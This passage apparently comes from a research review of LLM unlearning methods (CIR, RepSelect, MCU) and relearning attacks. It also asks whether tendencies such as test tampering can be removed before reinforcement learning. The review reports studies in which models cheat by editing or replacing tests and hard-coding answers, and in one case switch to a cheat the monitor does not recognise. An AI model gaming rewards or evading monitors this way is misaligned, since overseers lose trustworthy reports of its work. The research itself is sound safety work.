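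The method assumes that what many texts have in common is irrelevant to any particular fact. Sondej and Yang got the best results by computing the main directions from the forget set itself, which also avoids a separate pass through other data.

### The loss

CIR can filter the update from any unlearning loss. Sondej and Yang first tried lowering the logit of the harmful answer, but not below zero. This stopped the model from producing the answer but not from recognising it in a multiple-choice question. They therefore chose a loss that disrupts the MLP's output:

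$$L = \frac{\max(0,\; o \cdot o_0)}{n^2}$$

Here $o$ is the current output, $o_0$ is the original model's output for the same token, and $n$ is the average length of the original outputs. The loss reaches zero when the two outputs are perpendicular, so minimizing it has a natural stopping point, unlike gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss.

Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, instead reduces the cosine similarity between current and original activations. The model can do this without removing any of the original activation. For example, if the original vector is (1, 0), adding (0, 10) lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to about 0.1, but the dot product stays at 1, so the change would not lower CIR's loss.

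Circuit Breakers also acts on the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs. Sondej and Yang compared its loss with the MLP loss by training Llama-3.1-8B to forget cybersecurity facts. They changed only layers 6 to 12 and did no retain training. After an attempt to restore the facts, accuracy was 57.2% for the Circuit Breakers loss without CIR, 43.7% for the same loss with CIR, and 37.4% for the MLP loss with CIR. Much of the improvement therefore came from CIR's filtering, but the choice of loss also mattered.

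### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and one output. The first input is active in all biology text, and the second is active only for one hazardous fact. Ordinary biology sentences have activations (3, 0), and the sentence stating the fact has (3, 1). The average over many biology sentences is close to (3, 0), so removing its direction from (3, 1) leaves (0, 1).

To lower the output for the fact by 1, a plain update can take a step of size 0.1 along (3, 1). The filtered update needs a step of size 1 along (0, 1):

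| Update | Change in the two weights | Output for the fact | Output for other biology | Output for the fact after other biology is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (−0.3, −0.1) | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Filtered | (0, −1) | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

Later training on ordinary biology can change only the first weight, because the second input is zero. After the plain update, this training raises the first weight by 0.3 to repair the damage, which also reverses nine tenths of the unlearning. After the filtered update, there is no damage to repair. In either case, training on the fact itself could still restore it.

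In a real model, the shared and specific directions are harder to separate. If the second direction also carried some harmless knowledge, the larger filtered step would damage that knowledge more than the plain step would.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on WMDP questions that the model could answer better than by guessing. The final comparison used 112 questions on biology and 165 on cybersecurity. They had GPT-4.1 write three short sentences stating each fact, without padding, because unlearning harmless words does unnecessary damage.

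After unlearning all the facts, Sondej and Yang fine-tuned the model on 80% of them for 100 passes and tested it on the other 20%. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the attack could not directly teach the model the test answers. They add that a real attacker is unlikely to have the whole forget set. The final accuracies are based on only about 20 to 35 questions per subject.

Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so they let the loss rise by 3% for those methods. Even so, CIR reduced accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the better baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

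These ratios are so large partly because the baselines barely lowered accuracy. If CIR lowered accuracy by 40 points, an 80-fold advantage would mean the baseline lowered it by half a point. The ratio is also unstable; the NeurIPS version of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives 30 for biology and 6 for cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang's claim that CIR does 30 times less damage reflects only the two limits they set.

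The baselines failed in different ways. Gradient difference damaged performance on WikiText despite its retain training. On cybersecurity, Circuit Breakers at first unlearned the facts, but its retain training then abruptly restored them. CIR also needed retain training for its best results. Without it, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity.

CIR was also fast. Excluding evaluation, it took 251 seconds on one A100 GPU for biology (2.24 seconds per fact) and 201 seconds for cybersecurity (1.22 seconds per fact). Including evaluation, it took about five minutes for each subject. Circuit Breakers took 16 minutes for biology and 45 for cybersecurity, and gradient difference took 106 minutes for biology and 14 for cybersecurity.

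Some of the recovery on cybersecurity may have come from better guessing. The attack raised accuracy on 21 of the 28 questions that Sondej and Yang examined. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 questions, compared with 14% of the other seven. A model that had never learned the facts might make similar gains by learning to choose long answers, but the experiment did not include one as a control.

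### Does undamaging unlearning last?

Sondej and Yang argue that earlier methods fail because they damage general representations, which later training repairs. To support this, they compared 50 unlearning runs on cybersecurity facts. The retraining attack could restore accuracy only to its level when the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, so it could reverse only the unlearning done after that point.

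When CIR ran until the damage reached 1%, accuracy after the attack barely fell any further. The model still had more to unlearn, since the probability of generating the harmful answer kept falling, but the additional unlearning did not last. A developer who watches only that probability could therefore mistake suppression for removal.

However, all 50 runs used some form of CIR, so they do not show that every method that does little damage is durable. Sondej and Yang also chose the 0.1% threshold because it was the highest value that fitted the results.

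Results in their later paper, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), suggest that low damage to a model's general abilities is neither sufficient for durable unlearning nor strictly necessary. Older methods could suppress answers about animal abuse with little general damage, but relearning reversed almost all of the suppression. In another experiment, on biology facts, they progressively loosened the limit on how much damage their new method could do. The probability of the harmful answer after relearning fell from 7.7% to 0.5%, so the additional unlearning lasted, but at the loosest limit the model had lost almost a third of its MMLU score.

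### A comparison by another group

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tests CIR independently, also on Llama-3.1-8B. It uses a similar attack, with retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest, and adds CIR to both RMU and the MLP loss. The table gives accuracy in percent on WMDP and on the years of historical events:

| Method | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: retrained | Biology: unlearned | Biology: retrained | Years: unlearned | Years: retrained |
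|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| MLP loss | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| MLP loss with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP loss with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on years. CIR made unlearning more durable in every case, but with RMU the gains on the WMDP questions were small. With the MLP loss, CIR also reduced the damage. After cybersecurity unlearning, MMLU was 65.0% with CIR and 61.8% without it, compared with 65.1% originally.

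This confirms the direction of Sondej and Yang's result, but CIR did not make unlearning fully durable. Guessing would score 25%. With the MLP loss and CIR, the retrained model's margin above that score was about 12% of the original model's margin on biology and 37% on cybersecurity. Without CIR, the figures were 87% and 94%.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the paper's own method, removes the main directions from the MLP outputs before computing the loss. To explain why this should help, the paper derives an approximation for how much of a change along one direction later training reverses:

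$$\text{recovery} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps, and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma^2 T$ is 3, retraining reverses about 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only about 3% in the same time. The derivation assumes that the model responds almost linearly to training and that the retraining data have the same main directions as the forget set, which may not be true of unrelated data.

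The results of a direct test also fit the explanation. With the MLP loss and CIR, removing the main directions from the outputs lowered cybersecurity accuracy after retraining to 31.6%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 37.6%.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) did not test CIR because no model unlearned with it was publicly available. The paper reports that relearning defeated all the well-known unlearning methods it did test once the attacker had tried enough learning rates.

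### Later training on unrelated data

In their CIR experiments, Sondej and Yang retrained only on different facts from the same category, so these experiments do not measure erosion. The *RepSelect* experiments include unrelated data.

RepSelect keeps the idea behind CIR but uses gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss instead of the MLP loss. First, it trains a small temporary adapter on the forget set so that the unwanted material shows up clearly in the model's activations. It then adds up the gradients over one pass through the forget set, filters the total and takes a single step. The filter shrinks each main direction in proportion to its strength instead of removing it completely, and does this once on the activation side and once on the output-gradient side. If the strongest of the 512 directions is 100 times as strong as the weakest, the two reductions together leave 0.01% of the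 update along the strongest and all of it along the weakest.

Sondej and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn WMDP biology facts with RepSelect and with NPO, under the same limit on general damage. They then trained the models on different data for up to ten passes and recorded the highest average probability per token of the correct answers, in percent:

| Later training | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
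|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| 282 general biology texts | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| 282 unrelated WikiText passages | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |

RepSelect's effect did not erode after training on unrelated text, as Sondej and Yang's explanation predicts. But NPO's effect did not erode either. The NPO model's probability rose slightly after training on biology texts, but so did the original model's. NPO had unlearned little under the strict damage limit, so there was little to restore.

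The experiment therefore does not show that filtering prevented erosion. A stronger test would thoroughly suppress the facts in a second model without filtering, then train that model and the RepSelect model on the same unrelated data. It would also use more data, since 282 passages are few compared with the 6,000 examples that made He and colleagues' treated models cheat more often.

Sondej and colleagues now recommend computing the main directions from the retain set instead of the forget set, and shrinking them more strongly. This worked better in most of their tests covering people, sycophancy and animal abuse, and about as well on the WMDP facts. The filter then protects whatever matters for the retain texts, rather than whatever the forget texts have in common. The method's resistance to erosion may therefore depend on how closely the later training data resemble the retain set.

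### Filtering a negative reward

Sondej suggested that negative rewards could benefit from simple improvements in selectivity that need no additional compute. The mathematics allows it. If an answer has advantage $A$, and $\delta_t$ is the output gradient of its cross-entropy loss at token $t$, a simple reinforcement-learning step changes a matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta \, A \sum_t \delta_t \, x_t^\top$$

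With $A = -1$, this is the gradient-ascent step. A filtered version would be

$$\Delta W = -\eta \, A \; P \left( \sum_t \delta_t \, x_t^\top \right) Q$$

where $P$ removes the shared directions from the output gradients and $Q$ removes them from the activations. RepSelect already filters a gradient-ascent update, so applying it to a fresh unwanted answer would amount to filtering a reward of −1 for that answer.

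The developer would have to decide which updates to filter. If the same fixed filter applies to every answer, the baseline has no effect on the average update, because the filter is linear. But this would also keep the model from learning anything useful along the shared directions. If the filter applies only to penalised answers, their updates no longer offset those from rewarded answers along the shared directions, and the choice of baseline affects the average update. A compromise would be to use separate rewards for useful work and unwanted behaviour, and apply the filter to the whole update from the second reward.

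Filtering is also harder to use when the behaviour is rare. The average update from a negative reward already shrinks as the behaviour becomes less frequent, and filtering shrinks it further, by a factor of ten in the two-dimensional example. The developer might need larger steps to make any progress. There would also be few unwanted answers from which to estimate the main directions, although the developer could compute these directions from retain text instead.

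As with gradient projection, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient would make the filter less exact. RepSelect avoids this by using plain gradient steps.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies CIR or RepSelect to a negative reward. The closest work is Deng and colleagues' NTHR, because it compares internal states and prediction errors, which are the two factors of the update to the model's final matrix. But NTHR adjusts the penalty on whole tokens instead of removing directions, and Deng and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics, not how long the penalties' effect lasts.

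A LessWrong post, *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, proposes splitting reinforcement-learning updates by direction. Researchers would identify directions associated with changes in the model's persona, such as a turn towards cheating for reward, and apply only changes perpendicular to these to the model's main weights. This would keep reinforcement learning from creating a bad tendency, whereas a filtered penalty would try to remove one the model already has.

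CIR's central assumption is also less likely to hold when the developer wants to remove a tendency. Sondej and Yang point out that representations involved in deceptiveness or power-seeking may be common across training texts. PCA on such texts could then identify the tendency itself as a shared direction, and the filter would protect it from removal.

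## Whether a tendency can be removed before reinforcement learning begins

Sondej wants to remove tendencies mainly because reinforcement learning can strengthen them. In the 2025 post, Sondej and colleagues call reinforcement learning the main current source of misalignment, but they argue that it cannot create a tendency from nothing and can only strengthen what a model already tries. For example, a coding model that never tampers with its tests never gets rewarded for tampering. They conclude that developers should eradicate unwanted tendencies before reinforcement learning starts, though they expect some to appear during it anyway.

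Roger doubted that this required unlearning rather than ordinary training against the behaviour. He thought unlearning would add something only if it made the tendency hard to relearn, so that reinforcement learning could not easily update the model towards it.

### How rare the behaviour has to be

The policy gradient partly supports Sondej's premise. Suppose cheating has probability $p$ and earns more reward than honest work. An average REINFORCE step then raises the logit for cheating in proportion to $p(1-p)$. While $p$ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to $p^2$, so the time before cheating becomes common is roughly proportional to $1/p$ at the start of training. Lowering the starting rate from 1% to 0.01% makes that time about a hundred times longer. In the idealised GRPO that Davis and Recht analyse, the same reduction makes it only about ten times longer.

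A long run also gives rare behaviour many chances to appear. If a model cheats on one answer in 10,000, a run that samples 100,000 answers will contain about ten cheats. At one in a million, the run has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting point matters. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and could edit both the solution file and the test file. The reward depended only on whether the test passed, so a model could earn it by making the test always return "true". Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat.

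Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still almost never cheated after this fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it cheated on 96% of problems. When they removed the cheating solutions before the fine-tuning, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

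This supports Sondej's claim that the earlier tendency matters, but it also shows that a low cheating rate guarantees little. A developer who measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct just before reinforcement learning would have seen almost no cheating. The two models that cheated without any fine-tuning must have started with some tendency to cheat or found the trick by chance. Filtering the data kept a tendency from forming, which is easier than removing one.

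Cheating can also seem to go away during reinforcement learning itself. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model tried to rewrite its tests and failed, went back to solving the problems, and later rewrote the tests successfully.

### When a penalty is enough

Roger next argues that developers can simply penalise bad behaviour that they recognise. If they can't recognise it everywhere, they can train against it where checking is easy, but the model may learn to behave well only in those cases.

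Experiments support the first half. In *Steering RL Training*, a monitor with access to the truth penalised cheating answers or excluded them from training. The resulting models did at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible. Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties carried over to other tasks. As they increased the penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

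Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on a number game and penalised cheating that a monitor detected. The monitor recognised only one cheat, replacing the test with one that always passes. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this in 2.0% of answers and removed the rule that each number may appear only once in another 1.6%. Under the penalty, it stopped replacing the test altogether but removed the rule in about 26% of answers, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results.

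Ward and colleagues avoided this by using the monitor without a penalty. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to the model. Answers in which the monitor recognises cheating can update only one set, which the developer deletes after training. Cheating of every kind then fell to nearly zero, and the unrecognised kinds never rose above their original rates. One likely reason is that the model could keep earning rewards from the cheat that the monitor recognised, so training did not push it towards another. This result is encouraging for Sondej's hope that training on easy cases would generalise to hidden ones, but GRAFT works during reinforcement learning rather than before it.

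### Before, during or after

Roger listed three times at which a developer could train against bad behaviour in settings where it is easy to notice, and considered all of them "fine-ish". Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats by editing its tests, which a file comparison detects, and sometimes by hard-coding the expected answers, which is much harder to notice. The options are:

| Timing | What the developer trains | Samples available | Gain | Risk |
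|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Penalises edited tests on checked tasks, then starts ordinary reinforcement learning | Few fresh cheats, so stored ones may be necessary | Ordinary tasks rarely give the model a chance to earn rewards by cheating | Later training erodes the effect, or the model learns to cheat only by hard-coding |
| During | Mixes checked tasks into ordinary reinforcement learning | Fresh cheats whenever they appear | The penalty continues, so the effect has less chance to erode | Ordinary tasks reward hard-coding while checked tasks punish edits |
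| After | Finishes ordinary reinforcement learning, then penalises edited tests | Many fresh cheats if the habit has grown | No later training remains to erode the effect | The model stops editing tests but keeps hard-coding |

Sondej agreed that a model would probably learn to behave well only where checking is easy. He thought the danger was greatest if developers penalised obvious cheating while reinforcement learning accidentally rewarded subtle cheating, which he compared to sculpting the model to behave this way. He therefore preferred to remove the tendency before reinforcement learning, but was very unsure whether this would affect subtle cheating. Roger guessed that developers would do better to look harder for bad behaviour and fix the training tasks that reward it.

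To detect conditional behaviour, researchers need tasks on which they can recognise cheating but the model has no sign that anyone will. An example could be a programming task whose tests contradict its instructions, so that any solution that passes must be a cheat. If the treated model edits tests on 1% of checked tasks but passes 30% of the contradictory ones, the treatment has failed to remove hidden cheating. Researchers could then compare it with an untreated model that went through the same reinforcement learning, to learn whether hidden cheating merely survived the treatment or increased because the treatment blocked the obvious way to cheat. Sondej suggested an experiment with easy and hard-but-possible checks, but considered it outside the scope of his project.

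### Suppression followed by reinforcement learning

Roger later helped run the most direct test of the first timing. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They used synthetic documents, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded answers that followed the constitution. They then ran more reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules.

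One version rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with constitution training reached 60% by then and had almost caught up after 120 steps. When the constitution judge continued to score some of the other prompts, the rate after 120 steps was 65%. The rule against harm probably did not cause the slowdown, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much.

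Before this training, the models with constitution training had refused the disguised requests. They may have learned to answer them partly from borderline requests, since the reward also favoured helpful answers to those. If so, this weakens Sondej's premise, because reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more likely by rewarding similar behaviour, even when the model hardly ever produces the behaviour itself.

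The experiment also shows how easily a model learns to behave differently in settings with different rewards. The original model learned to answer most of the disguised requests, but it answered undisguised requests of the same kind barely more often than before.

The second version used coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on programming problems with contradictory tests rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with constitution training also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of each training step, did not reduce the cheating. Those questions were single-turn conversations, while the cheating took place in long coding tasks, so good behaviour in one setting again did not carry over to the other.

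This is an imperfect test of Sondej's proposal. On one of the two sets of contradictory coding tasks, the models with constitution training already cheated about as often as the original model before the final stage, so the training had not suppressed the tendency there. Khursheed and colleagues also used LoRA at every stage. LoRA made Xu and colleagues' backdoors less durable, and it may have done the same to the constitution training.

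Some effects of the earlier training lasted. After learning to cheat at coding, the models with constitution training still cheated about half as often as the original on simple text tasks unlike the coding problems. Khursheed and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the effects of alignment training mostly persisted through later reinforcement learning, and suggest this was because the later training did not reward the opposite behaviour.

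Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that even a little opposing data can greatly weaken a trained tendency. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for assigning trading ships, then fine-tuned it on examples where following the charter and maximising profit gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

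Further training can weaken a model's alignment even when the new data don't oppose it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) continued training two aligned versions of Qwen3-32B on harmless, unrelated data. The alignment effect faded in both, though more slowly in the version that had also been trained on documents explaining the desired behaviour. This happened even though the later data were the model's own reasoning traces. The result comes from a single run.

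These studies all installed good behaviour before the later training. None used an unlearning method to remove a tendency, ran reinforcement learning that could reward it, and compared the result with applying ordinary negative rewards beforehand. No such experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest support for Sondej's idea comes from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), where extra training that discouraged cheating across many contexts suppressed it during reinforcement learning. Without that training, the cheating rate reached 49.8%. The paper hypothesises, in line with Sondej's idea, that the model had fewer chances to try cheating and be rewarded for it.

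### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

Removing a tendency may also need a different method from removing facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) compared removing dangerous knowledge with removing toxic language in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

A modified version of RMU for removing knowledge compares only the directions of the model's activations and uses REINFORCE to adjust the balance between forgetting and retention during training. When applied to toxic text, the same objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

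They therefore trained a probe at each of several layers to distinguish toxic from harmless text. The direction that marked toxicity differed considerably between layers, so a single direction could not represent it throughout the model. Their second objective uses a separate direction $d_i$ for each layer $i$:

$$L_{forget} = \sum_i (h_i \cdot d_i)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text. The loss is zero when every activation is perpendicular to its layer's toxicity direction. This objective reduced toxicity by 6–24% when applied to nine layers.

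Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and retention in one score. They rescale MMLU accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, then multiply it by a measure of how little of the target remains. With a toxicity rate of 0.2 and an MMLU accuracy of 62.5%, for example, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The results were:

| Model | Knowledge: untreated | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new method | Toxicity: untreated | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new method |
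|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The new toxicity method has the best toxicity score on every model, but most of the gains are small. The zero for Llama means the knowledge method reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy to about the level of guessing.

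The comparison does not show that facts and tendencies need different methods. The toxicity objective also had little effect when Atil and colleagues applied it to only one or two layers, so its advantage may come largely from changing more of the model. They report no test of the nine-layer objective on dangerous knowledge, and no relearning test for either target. Toxic wording is easier to recognise than a tendency such as extortion, which can be worded politely.

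In a comment under the 2025 post, Sondej described a two-day-old trial aimed at a tendency closer to extortion, that of making threats. He used an early form of the filtering behind CIR, which disrupted the model's performance on Wikipedia text much less than the baseline did. Adversarial fine-tuning still brought the threats back, though they seemed to return somewhat more slowly than with the baseline. Sondej said the trial needed more results and suggested testing for erosion on unrelated data. The evidence is very preliminary, and the trial involved no reinforcement learning.

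### Keeping the tendency from forming

If the unwanted tendency comes from the training data, a developer may be able to prevent the model from learning it. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, often still in capitals.

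An instruction to answer in Spanish already makes Spanish answers likely, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less. In a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the same idea with a coding model trained on solutions with hard-coded answers. They changed the training prompts to ask for hard-coded solutions. When the trained model was then prompted without that request, it wrote proper solutions.

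Wichers and colleagues studied inoculation only in supervised fine-tuning and point out that the developer must know the unwanted behaviour in advance. They also found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests. Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. Khalifa and colleagues nearly eliminated cheating at test time with inoculation, but the model solved fewer problems correctly than with penalties or filtered data. In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, inoculation reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

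Inoculation also relies on conditional behaviour, since the model may still cheat when someone asks it to. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against broad misalignment could still show it under the prompt "You write insecure code", which had not appeared in training. The tendency therefore remained, and a prompt the developer had not anticipated could bring it out.
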